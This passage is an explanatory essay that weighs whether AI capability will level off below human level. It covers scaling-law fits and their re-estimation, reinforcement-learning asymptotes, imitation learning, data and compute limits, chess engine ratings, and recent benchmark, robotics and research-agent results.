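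Guerzhoy also rejects the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Van Rooij and colleagues made the engineer's job easier in several ways, such as by supplying perfect data, but they also made it harder by requiring a method that works on every distribution. They didn't show that these changes make the job easier overall.

Current AI systems are hard to reconcile with the theorem. Its standard is performance only slightly better than chance, and language models predict the next word of human text far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues can reply that success in simple situations is compatible with intractability, and that the models' errors would be overwhelming across the full range of human situations. That reply is consistent, but it means we can't use the theorem to predict how well any particular system will perform. Behaving like a person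 is also different from performing as well as one. A chess program that makes better moves than any human is not human-like, but it meets the standard for human level at chess. Van Rooij and colleagues could let $B_s$ stand for competent behaviour instead, but they would still have to show that competent behaviour is too hard to learn.

Part of their case survives. They argue that nobody can call human-level AI inevitable without a feasible procedure that provably finds it, and Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof of inevitability. This counts against the "must" in the crossing claim, but not against the weaker claim that success is likely. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is feasible to learn, and he allows that we may never find the right inductive biases.

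### Which arguments would establish a ceiling?

If Landgrebe and Smith were right, every machine, including every machine that learns, would have a ceiling below human level. If the Ingenia Theorem applied to human behaviour, it would impose a practical ceiling on learning that behaviour from examples, but it would not rule out reaching human level in other ways, such as by copying a brain in detail. Even if Dreyfus and Mitchell are right about the first-step fallacy, it only removes one reason for expecting success, which is that machines have already succeeded at something. It does not establish a ceiling.

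Both arguments struggle to identify a limit that applies to machines but not to people. People cope with a complex world using imperfect models, so complexity can't be what keeps machines below human level. The arbitrary patterns in Perfect-vs-Chance don't establish such a limit either, because nobody has shown that people can learn them. To repair either argument, somebody would have to identify a cognitive task that people can do and prove that no feasible learning method could ever do it as well.

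## Do today's training methods have ceilings?

Nobody has proved that every kind of machine learning must stop short of human level, but a particular training method could still have a ceiling, and researchers can look for one by experiment. Developers train today's language models mainly in two stages. During pre-training, a model learns to predict text, mostly written by people. During reinforcement learning, it attempts problems and learns to favour what worked. Researchers have fitted curves with an asymptote to results from both stages, but these fits may be weaker evidence for the asymptote view than they first appear.

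### The floor under prediction error

In pre-training, the model receives the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. Lower loss is better, so a ceiling on performance would be a value that the loss could not fall below.

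Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted one formula to the results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, which are the model's adjustable values, and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. The fit gave $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. As the model and its training data grow, the two fractions shrink towards zero, leaving only $E$, the irreducible loss.

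The researchers then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of $1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163$, or about 1.94, so the model gives the right token a typical probability of 14%. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so making both the model and its data a thousand times larger would take a million times as much computing, and would lower the loss only to 1.72. According to the formula, increasing size and data always lowers the loss, but never all the way to 1.69.

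The position of the floor is less certain than the formula makes it look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and got different constants when they fitted the formula again. The original researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because they had averaged the errors instead of adding them up. Rounding the constants for publication made the fit worse still.

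| | Original constants | Re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, $E$ | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Loss due to limited size (70 billion parameters) | 0.083 | 0.082 |
| Loss due to limited data (1.4 trillion tokens) | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Predicted loss with both a thousand times larger | 1.72 | 1.83 |

The two versions nearly agree about Chinchilla, which was only a few times larger than the largest models in the fit. They disagree more than three times as much about the floor, which is infinitely far beyond the data. Besiroglu and colleagues put a standard error of 0.03 on their value of $E$, but that assumes the formula keeps its shape at any size. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in computing power between the fitted and predicted models grows. The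 formula's practical advice, to increase size and data in roughly equal proportions, doesn't depend on knowing where the floor is. That advice has held up better, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms it.

### What the irreducible loss measures

Even a precise value of $E$ would not measure intelligence. Hoffmann and colleagues describe it as the "entropy of natural text", meaning the part of text that nobody could predict. If a text were a record of fair coin tosses, the best possible loss would be $\ln 2$, or 0.69, for a genius and a simple program alike. Ordinary writing is also partly unpredictable, since the word after "Dear" in a letter could be any of thousands of names. In the derivation of the formula, $E$ is the loss of the best predictor of any kind that sees the same amount of preceding text. This limit applies to people too, so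 it can't be what keeps machines below them.

People are much further from this floor than machines are. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) paid volunteers to guess the next token in passages from the web. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, was right 56% of the time, and even a tiny model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't help much, since the seven people who made over 500 guesses each still scored between 26% and 32%. The gap was much smaller when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, so some of it may come from people's unfamiliarity with word fragments. People also did worse than fairly small models in a second experiment, where they judged which of two tokens was more likely.

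Machines achieved a lower loss than people years ago, when they were still plainly worse at most intellectual work. A loss curve can also be almost flat while abilities are still changing a great deal. Suppose a model writes proofs of a thousand tokens, and one token in each proof decides whether the argument works. If the model's probability for that token rises from 1% to 99%, its average loss falls by less than 0.005, but the model goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding.

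A fitted $E$ leaves some room for the asymptote view, because it includes any pattern that a type of model can't learn at any size, as well as the unpredictability of text. According to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), diffusion models, which produce text by filling in gaps all over a passage instead of writing from left to right, have a higher irreducible loss than ordinary language models. If $E$ measured only the text, it would be the same for both. Some of the difference may be an artefact, because researchers usually calculate only an upper bound on a diffusion model's loss. A shortcoming of today's standard design could also be adding to its $E$, but nobody can tell how much, because nobody knows the true entropy of text.

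### Does learning from people limit a learner to human ability?

A perfect predictor of human text would continue an amateur's essay as the amateur would, and an expert's proof as the expert would. This suggests that imitation has a limit at human level, which is too high to support the asymptote view. The more serious worry is that imitation is never perfect. If a model always makes a few mistakes that the people it imitates wouldn't, it could keep improving without ever matching them.

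However, a model trained to imitate people can surpass them, for at least two reasons. One is that text records many facts that its writers could not have predicted. A chemist writes down the result of an experiment after seeing it, but a model has to predict the result without seeing it. The model can reduce its loss by learning more about chemistry than the chemist knew.

The other is that a model can avoid the mistakes of the players it learns from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models on chess games by weak players, rated only up to 1,000 or up to 1,300, and the models played better than any of those players. The researchers had the models choose the most probable move nearly every time, instead of picking moves in proportion to their probability. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the other 60% divide equally among six different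 blunders. A model that always picks the most common move would find the best move every time, while one that matched the players' frequencies would find it 40% of the time.

Picking the most common answer corrects mistakes only when people make different ones, so it can't correct a misconception that all the experts share. If 60% of players made the same blunder, the model would always make it too. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outplay them, and they think less varied data is the reason. Their positive result still refutes the claim that an imitator can never outdo its teachers, but chess at that level is far from the best human play.

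David Cropley, who studies creativity at the University of South Australia, claimed in 2025 to have found a mathematical limit on what language models can create. He defines creativity as effectiveness times novelty. A language model that picks a probable next word is being effective but not novel, and the reverse holds for an improbable word. If $p$ is the word's probability, creativity is

$$p \times (1-p)$$

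which is never more than 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cropley equates this with the level of an amateur.

The arithmetic is correct, but the formula doesn't describe creative work well. People judge the novelty of a story or a theory as a whole, and ordinary words can make up a very unusual text. A sequence of a hundred words, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of less than one in $10^{30}$. The formula would also limit human writers to 0.25, since their next words have probabilities too. To get a limit for machines alone, Cropley has to assume that a model can judge how effective something is only by how common it is. That is at best true of a model that only imitates. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that work, however rare they are.

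### Could the data run out?

Even if a model trained by imitation can surpass the people it imitates, it needs a great deal of their writing. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, argues that limited data will stop AI's rapid growth. People have put most of their knowledge into books and onto the internet, and AI companies already train on much of this material, about 10% by the writer's guess. Because steady gains require exponentially more data, the other 90% would bring only small improvements.

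Under the Chinchilla formula, training a 70-billion-parameter model on ten times as much data would lower its loss by about 0.08 with the original constants and 0.04 with the new ones. Either drop is only about 30% of the gap between the model's loss and the lowest loss the formula allows. The writer is probably right that more text of the same kind has limited value, although such a small drop in loss can come with important changes in ability.

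The writer then considers where new data could come from. Cameras and microphones on everybody's heads would mostly record things that books already explain better. Simulations work well for chess and Go because the rules cover everything the program has to deal with. But a simulation of the real world contains only what its designers already know. To learn anything else, AI systems would have to run experiments, which take time.

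These arguments are about speed, and the writer's conclusion doesn't support the asymptote view. The writer thinks AI's upper limit is probably "a very very intelligent human being" who remembers all of human knowledge. A machine like that would be well past human level, at least in everything people have written about.

A reader objected that scaling laws describe particular algorithms, and that human learning shows more efficient ones are possible. The writer conceded that the part about algorithms was the post's weakest, but pointed to the head start that evolution gives a newborn's brain. Another reader pointed out that people got from identifying plants to quantum physics over many generations, collecting new information at every step. If machines have to do the same, the need for new information will slow them down, but it didn't stop people, so it isn't a reason to expect machines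 to stop short of human intelligence.

Developers can also train models on text that other models wrote. Without a check on quality, this tends to lose information. Suppose a fact appears in one text out of a thousand, and a model writes a thousand new texts with the same frequencies. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, and a successor trained only on those texts can't recover it. Each later generation can lose more facts in the same way.

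Checking a model's answers changes this, because it adds information the model didn't have. If a model solves a problem correctly once in ten attempts and a program can recognise the correct attempt, developers can train on that attempt and throw away the other nine. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 40,000 mathematical solutions written by a larger model and selected in this way. After this training, Google's Gemma model got worse at everything they tested outside mathematics, and a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba got worse at many things but better at some tests of knowledge and planning. The larger model was also a Qwen model, and the researchers think this similarity protected the smaller one.

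### Fitted ceilings in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning takes checking further, because the model trains on its own attempts without needing a solution to imitate. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied how far this goes. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters.

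The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer to each of a large set of mathematics problems, 16 times per problem. An automatic checker marked the answers. After every 100 rounds of training, the researchers measured the model's pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They then fitted a sigmoid to the results:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_C$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours, and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the asymptote, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited training. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of training needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises.

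Different training recipes had different asymptotes. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised $A$ from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, and then varied it:

| Version of ScaleRL | GPU-hours to half the gain | Asymptote $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| Room for longer reasoning | 11,272 | 0.645 |
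| More attempts per training step | 10,909 | 0.645 |
| Much larger model | 4,242 | 0.710 |

According to the fitted curves, the standard version achieves 97% of its total gain within 16,000 GPU-hours. The version with room for longer reasoning has achieved only 66% of its total gain by then, but it is projected to level off at a higher point. The standard version's limit therefore came partly from how much the model was allowed to write, so its flattening did not show that reinforcement learning had nearly reached its limit on these problems.

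In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, then trained for another 50,000, and the results closely followed the prediction. This is better evidence for a real asymptote than a good fit to past data, though it covers only one doubling of the training. Three repeated runs of the standard recipe gave asymptotes within about 0.02 of each other. Many changes to the recipe made no larger difference to the asymptote and affected only how fast the model approached it.

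As the researchers say, the equation describes one model trained on one set of problems. Its asymptote is the ceiling of one training recipe, and the table shows that another recipe can easily have a higher one. That ceiling can't be compared with human level, because the study has no human score on the same problems. The method would also have found a ceiling whatever the data looked like, because the fitting program considered only values of $A$ between 0.45 and 0.80.

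The estimated ceiling also depends on the choice of curve. The researchers tried a power law, the kind of formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used for pre-training. Fitted to the same data from the first half of the longest run, it put the asymptote at 1.0, which implies no ceiling short of the model solving everything. Leaving out a few thousand more hours at the start changed that to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, and the run did level off near 0.65, so the sigmoid was clearly the better choice here.

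Cheng and colleagues compared the sigmoid with a log-linear curve, which adds the same number of points each time training doubles and never levels off. They fitted both to two Qwen models over 200 training steps, and the curves were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued to step 350, almost doubling the computing used. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off on several tests, as the sigmoid had predicted. A log-linear curve can't fit a percentage score forever, because the score can't exceed 100%. But it may fit for as long as anyone can afford to train, in which case the ceiling has no practical effect.

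### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

Reinforcement learning might have a different kind of ceiling if it only makes models more reliable at what they could already do. To test this, researchers compare how often a model solves a problem in one attempt with how often it solves it at least once in many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 0.1% of the time. Its average for a single attempt is 30%. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, it is almost certain to solve the first and has a 64% chance of solving the second, so its average is 82%. If reinforcement learning changes the success rates to 90% and zero, the average for one attempt rises to 45%, but the average for 1,024 attempts falls to 50%. The model is better in ordinary use but can no longer solve the harder problem.

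Cheng and colleagues often found this pattern, especially in mathematics. But training a Qwen model on mathematics raised its success on BoxNet, a task it had rarely managed before, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. So reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model solves, at least within a fixed number of attempts.

They also compared the Qwen model's strategies before and after training, on 240 questions with 16 answers each. After training, it used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its later answers used a strategy it had not used on the same question before training. On one programming question, all 16 of the earlier answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the later ones used a faster search.

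The model may already have used the new strategies occasionally. If it used a strategy 2% of the time, there is a 72% chance that none of its 16 earlier answers used it. Cheng and colleagues prove that making rare strategies more common is enough to widen the range of solved problems. But their mathematical model starts with a fixed list of strategies, so it can't be used to determine whether training ever adds one. Khatri and colleagues mention an earlier project, ProRL, that reported strategies beyond the original model's abilities after unusually long training.

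If reinforcement learning can't add new strategies, its results depend on the strategies the model learned in pre-training. This would limit a single round of training more than it would limit the field. A strategy that was rare before training and common afterwards can become a building block for longer solutions, and developers can use the successful solutions to train the next model. Repeating this process requires a reliable way to check answers, which is available for mathematics problems with known answers and programs with automatic tests, but not for a good deal of other human work.

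### Will new methods replace exhausted ones?

Each training method may have its own ceiling, so the asymptote view depends on whether people will keep finding better methods. As Carlini described, reinforcement learning has already raised language models above the level where gains from pre-training seemed to be leveling off in late 2024.

A succession of new methods doesn't guarantee human-level intelligence any more than a succession of improvements does. Each method might raise the ceiling by only half as much as the last, like the gains of the halving machine.

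One reason to expect substantial new methods is that developers haven't yet had much need for them. As long as larger models and longer training bring dependable gains, they are a safe investment. If the gains stopped, companies could shift thousands of researchers and enormous amounts of computing power to the search for new methods. This argument assumes that investors would keep paying during the stall, and they might not.

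It also assumes that effort is what's missing. Critics often say that language models lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience as people do at work. Developers normally fix a model's parameters before releasing it, so the model can use what it reads during a conversation but doesn't permanently learn from it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that any change to the later stages of training can turn a language model into a true continual learner. If he is right, developers might have to start over with a new design, and nobody knows how long it would take to find one.

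Some defenders of present methods think the obstacle to continual learning is mostly economic. A company that releases a new model every few months has little reason to let each customer's copy develop separately, because the customer would have to start again with the next release. That may explain why developers haven't made continual learning a priority, but it doesn't show that they could do it well. A new employee might need five or ten examples to learn a simple office task. A system that needed a hundred times as many would need 500 or 1,000, and hardly anyone would have the patience to train it.

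Neither side can settle this question from the history of technology. People remember the transistor because it replaced the vacuum tube, but airliners have had no comparable successor for sixty years. However, doubts about present language models apply to only one design, and the view that progress will level off below human-level intelligence is right only if every later design fails too.

### Data, power and money

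New methods also need resources, which may grow more slowly than they have so far. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a hundred times more computing power is best used to train a model about ten times larger on about ten times more text. By their estimates, a model with 10 trillion parameters should train on 216 trillion tokens, over 150 times as many as Chinchilla did. Reinforcement learning needs less new material, because a model can attempt the same problems repeatedly. Khatri and colleagues scaled up their training by reusing about 53,000 problems many times. But the problems eventually become too easy for the model to learn from, and their method, ScaleRL, drops those the model already solves at least 90% of the time.

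Part of the recent progress from reinforcement learning also took little computing, and that can't last. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for its model R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the computing used for pre-training. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its own use more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Starting from DeepSeek's proportions, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total computing for training by about a third. A second tenfold increase multiplies the total by 3.5, and a third multiplies it by 8. If each tenfold increase improves performance by the same amount, the computing needed for each further gain grows rapidly.

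A limit on spending would slow progress but might not stop it. Genewein and colleagues estimated that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, of which a factor of 2.5 comes from rising investment. If investment stopped rising, better hardware and algorithms would still multiply it by 4.5 a year. If hardware also stopped improving, algorithms alone would multiply it by three, and a tenfold increase would take about two years instead of one. One reader of *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* cites a similar estimate for algorithms, from Epoch AI, of about 2.5 times a year. The post itself predicts that these gains will shrink, as they did for sorting algorithms, where the largest improvements came within a few years of the first methods. Algorithmic progress may also depend on more computing power for experiments, in which case a freeze on spending would slow it too.

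Electricity could hold developers back in the same way, but it seems unlikely to set a permanent limit below human level. According to the same writer, a brain runs on about 12 watts, so it uses roughly 2,100 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years. If a processor in a data centre draws one kilowatt, the longest run by Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 kilowatt-hours, nearly fifty times as much, to improve a fairly small model at mathematics. This comparison leaves out the head start that evolution gave the brain. Still, present methods use far more energy than learning physically requires, so engineers have a lot of room to make them more efficient before power becomes a fundamental limit.

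## Where has machine learning passed human performance, and where has it not?

Any limit on machine learning must be at least as high as what it has already achieved. Programs play chess and Go far better than any person, and language models now beat the average person on a puzzle test that they almost completely failed in early 2025. But they are still clumsy at controlling robots, have not matched people at open-ended research, and make mistakes that few people would make. A machine's score is hard to interpret here without a human score for comparison, which many reports of new results don't include.

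### Chess and Go

Human chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, the record Magnus Carlsen set in 2014. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program with a rating of about 800 existed by 1957. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above Garry Kasparov's 2851, the highest rating any person had achieved by then. Programs therefore took about 49 years to get from beginner level to better than the best person. The 1957 date is rough because it comes from a chart whose sources are unknown. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, which most people remember as the end date, but winning one short match doesn't prove that a program is stronger overall.

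Go programs took over thirty years to get from beginner level to top human level. According to Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, they were probably better than beginners by 1987, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017. Because that match had only three games, Grace also cites a new version of AlphaGo, announced that October, which won 89 out of 100 games against the May version. If the May version could win just 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the new version should win at least half of its games against him, because odds of 11 to 89 and odds of 89 to 11 cancel out.

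Only the Go result came from machine learning. Rybka searched through possible moves and judged positions by rules its programmer had written, whereas AlphaGo learned from games how to judge positions. The best chess programs now use neural networks too.

Chess programs improved for half a century while remaining worse than the best people. In 1987, thirty years after the first program, the best one on a leading rating list had 1923 points, over 900 short of Kasparov's eventual peak. Machines overtook the best players within another twenty years, so those first thirty years would have been misleading evidence for the asymptote view. Skilled people are so much better than beginners that a machine can spend decades between the two levels while still far from its own ceiling.

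Programs can also improve quickly from the low end of human performance to the high end. AI Impacts (2020) found that programs that sort photographs into categories took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

### Have chess engines levelled off?

Chess programs have kept improving since they surpassed human players. If their playing strength has a limit, it is above human level.

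AI Impacts took its later ratings from a list that the Swedish Chess Computer Association kept by playing engines against one another. The top rating barely changed between the end of 2008 (3238) and the end of 2013 (3241), though this may partly reflect which engines the association chose to test. Engines had not reached their limit, because the top rating rose to 3366 by 2016, on the same type of computer, and to 3573 by 2020. It then levelled off again, gaining only 13 points in three years to reach 3586 at the end of 2023, when the association closed the list. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) gave one engine a rating of 3610 that May, but after only 297 games.

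Newer lists give a different picture. Pohl (2026), who tests engines on his own computers, has played each recent release of the engine Stockfish against the latest one for 3,000 games:

| Release | Date | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | June 2023 | 3811 |
| Stockfish 16.1 | February 2024 | 3830 |
| Stockfish 17 | September 2024 | 3846 |
| Stockfish 17.1 | May 2025 | 3857 |
| Stockfish 18 | January 2026 | 3875 |
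| Stockfish 19 | September 2026 | 3905 |

Stockfish's rating has risen about 30 points a year, and the latest gain is the largest, so the table shows no levelling off. However, Pohl starts the games from openings chosen to prevent draws. These openings strongly favour White, who won 9,835 of Stockfish 19's 27,000 games, while Black won 40. Strong engines draw far more often from more even positions, which shrinks the differences between their ratings. If two engines drew 98% of their games and the better one won the rest, it would score 51% and be rated only 7 points higher.

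The testing group CCRL also rates engines at Fischer random chess, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order. The top rating was 4090 in December 2025 (CCRL, 2025) and 4101 in September 2026, according to *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026). This change is hardly measurable. Torch v4, the December leader, dropped from 4090 to 4081 with no change to the program, because the testers had added more games. But the new leader was 20 points ahead of it on the September list, so engines were still getting slightly better.

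Chess has a ceiling, because nobody can play better than perfectly. In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel (2026), a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, predicts that no engine will ever pass a rating of 4000. He reasons that chess is a draw with best play. Once an engine can always hold the draw, even a perfect opponent can't beat it, so no opponent can build up a much higher rating. Two weeks later, sixteen engines were already above 4000 on CCRL's list. This doesn't refute him because, as Pohl points out, engines earn these ratings against other engines, so they aren't comparable with human ratings.

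Friedel gives no calculation for the figure of 4000. The University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), notes for a course on measuring chess skill, contains one. If a player is $\Delta$ points below an opponent, its expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{\Delta/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. The notes suggest that today's best engines, with enough thinking time and a little randomness, could plausibly score at least 25% against any opponent at all, for example by drawing half their games. An expected score of 25% corresponds to a gap of 191 points, so perfect play would be at most about 200 points above such an engine. The notes put perfect play at somewhere between 3500 and 4000.

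Even the bottom of that range is over 600 points above Carlsen's record, so a perfect player would score about 97% against him. Chess is therefore a good example of progress towards an asymptote far above human level. The novelist Hugh Howey, in *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, takes it as a model for intelligence in general and expects machines to hit a limit "at some multiple beyond us". But the limit in chess comes from the rules of the game. Most work has no equivalent of a forced draw, so chess offers little guidance about whether other abilities have a limit, or where it would be.

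### Three recent benchmarks

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The average person scores 60%. A leading model scored 3.0% in May 2025, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for its model GPT-6 Astra.

A contest gave results similar to those in the company's own table, which isn't independent evidence. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of that year's ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25% on puzzles that the organisers keep private, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Entries had to run offline, so they couldn't look anything up or consult a larger model over the internet. These results would be hard to explain by leaked answers. The winning score is above the average person's 60%, but human level in the strict sense requires machines to match people who are good at such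 puzzles.

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, and the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%. Epoch had corrected the problems in between and reduced their number from 50 to 43, but that can't explain the improvement. The new score corresponds to 42 problems out of 43. If the test still had 50 problems and the model had failed all seven additional ones, it would have scored 84%. A human score is harder to interpret because the problems come from different branches of mathematics, and a specialist in one may be unable to solve problems in another. GPT-6 Astra probably does better on the whole set than any individual mathematician, but a group of specialists working together would be a fairer comparison.

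The newest of the three, ARC-AGI-3, puts the player in simple computer games without explaining the rules or the goal. People can solve every game. When the test came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50%. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, at a cost of $26,000.

That figure depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can remember between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features. Only the lower score allows a fair comparison with other companies' models. There is also a case for using the higher score when comparing the model with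 people, because people playing a game also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. Faisal reports that by December OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a similar harness, and that a contest entry from the company Tufa Labs had scored 72.56% in the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition.

A poor harness can also make models appear to have reached a limit. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described a game in which no leading model had got past the first of six levels on the official harness. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six once it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress its memory when it ran out of room. OpenAI had an interest in blaming the harness, but if its account is accurate, the models' failure on this game reflected the memory they had been given more than their reasoning.

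### Robots, office work and research

Machines do much worse when they have to handle objects. In November 2026 the company Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot by writing code, while a separate program kept it balanced. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71.0 out of 100, with partial credit for unfinished tasks, and fully completed the task in 61 of 100 attempts. According to Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, all nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages. But none got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put only five dishes in the rack. Whenever they got a box onto a shelf, they did it by pressing the box between the robot's palms instead of gripping it. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine broke a dish at least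 once after being told it was fragile.

Almost any adult can load a washing machine with their own hands, but they might also struggle if they had to do it through this robot, with its three-fingered hands. A person operating the same robot would be the right comparison for judging the models apart from the body. The controls matter too. Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment in which physical robot arms had to stand three bottles upright. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in five out of ten attempts with the original control software and in all ten with better software. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, compared with a few seconds for a person.

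Robots that specialise in one job do better. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is impressive for a robot, but nobody can say how far it is from human level without knowing the workers' error rate.

The same gap makes it hard to judge machines at office work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's results for several tests of professional tasks, all of which compare models with other models. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step assignments, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. Lower cost is progress, but it can't bring a machine closer to human level at a task it fails.

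One of those tests gives some idea of reliability. Models had to answer questions using real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions. It got each remaining question wrong at least once, so its average accuracy was between 62.5% and 92.5%. An employer who needs the right figure every time would still have to check its work. Human analysts also make mistakes, but theirs may be in different places, where a colleague knows to look.

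Research without a fixed answer is another weak point. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all of the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and another human team given the same questions might also have had its work rejected. Still, the result fits a common pattern in which machines do well at the parts of a job that have a clear test of success and worse at deciding what is worth finding out.

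None of these examples shows machine scores stalled below human scores for years. Handling objects is the best candidate, since people have been trying to build dexterous robots for decades. But the humanoid benchmark only appeared in November, too recently to show a long stall, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 25 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, released less than three months earlier. Even a stall of several years would be weak evidence of a ceiling, as the five flat years on the Swedish chess list suggest.

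### Mistakes that people wouldn't make

Melanie Mitchell writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that today's systems do very well but then fail unexpectedly. We can safely assume that a person who can solve hard mathematics problems can also solve easy ones, but the same inference fails for language models, which may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when it is worded differently.

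Mitchell gives an example from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant remarks to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because size doesn't affect the count, but a model that treats every number as part of the calculation might subtract five. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems like this. Those models are old, and irrelevant numbers mislead schoolchildren too, so this weakness may not last. Mitchell claims more broadly that such failures haven't gone away as the systems have improved. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental.

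If Mitchell and Sutskever are right, high benchmark scores overstate how close machines are to human level, because a job contains many situations that no test covers. Suppose a model is better than people in 95 out of 100 kinds of situation and fails completely in the rest. It would beat them on most tests, but anyone who used it for a year would run into its failures repeatedly. These gaps may not be permanent, though. To support the asymptote view, someone would have to find a kind of failure that persists across generations of models, testing each generation on new examples so that developers can't train the old ones away.

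### How the choice of tests distorts the record

Researchers write benchmarks for tasks that machines can't do yet, and lose interest in them once machines can. The result of a survey therefore depends on which tests it includes. Suppose researchers write ten new tests every year and machines master each one after three years. Machines will then always be behind people on thirty tests. After twenty years they will have mastered 170 others, which hardly anyone runs any more. A critic who looks at the current tests will find machines failing all of them every year, however fast they improve, while an enthusiast who looks at the old ones will find that machines have mastered them all.

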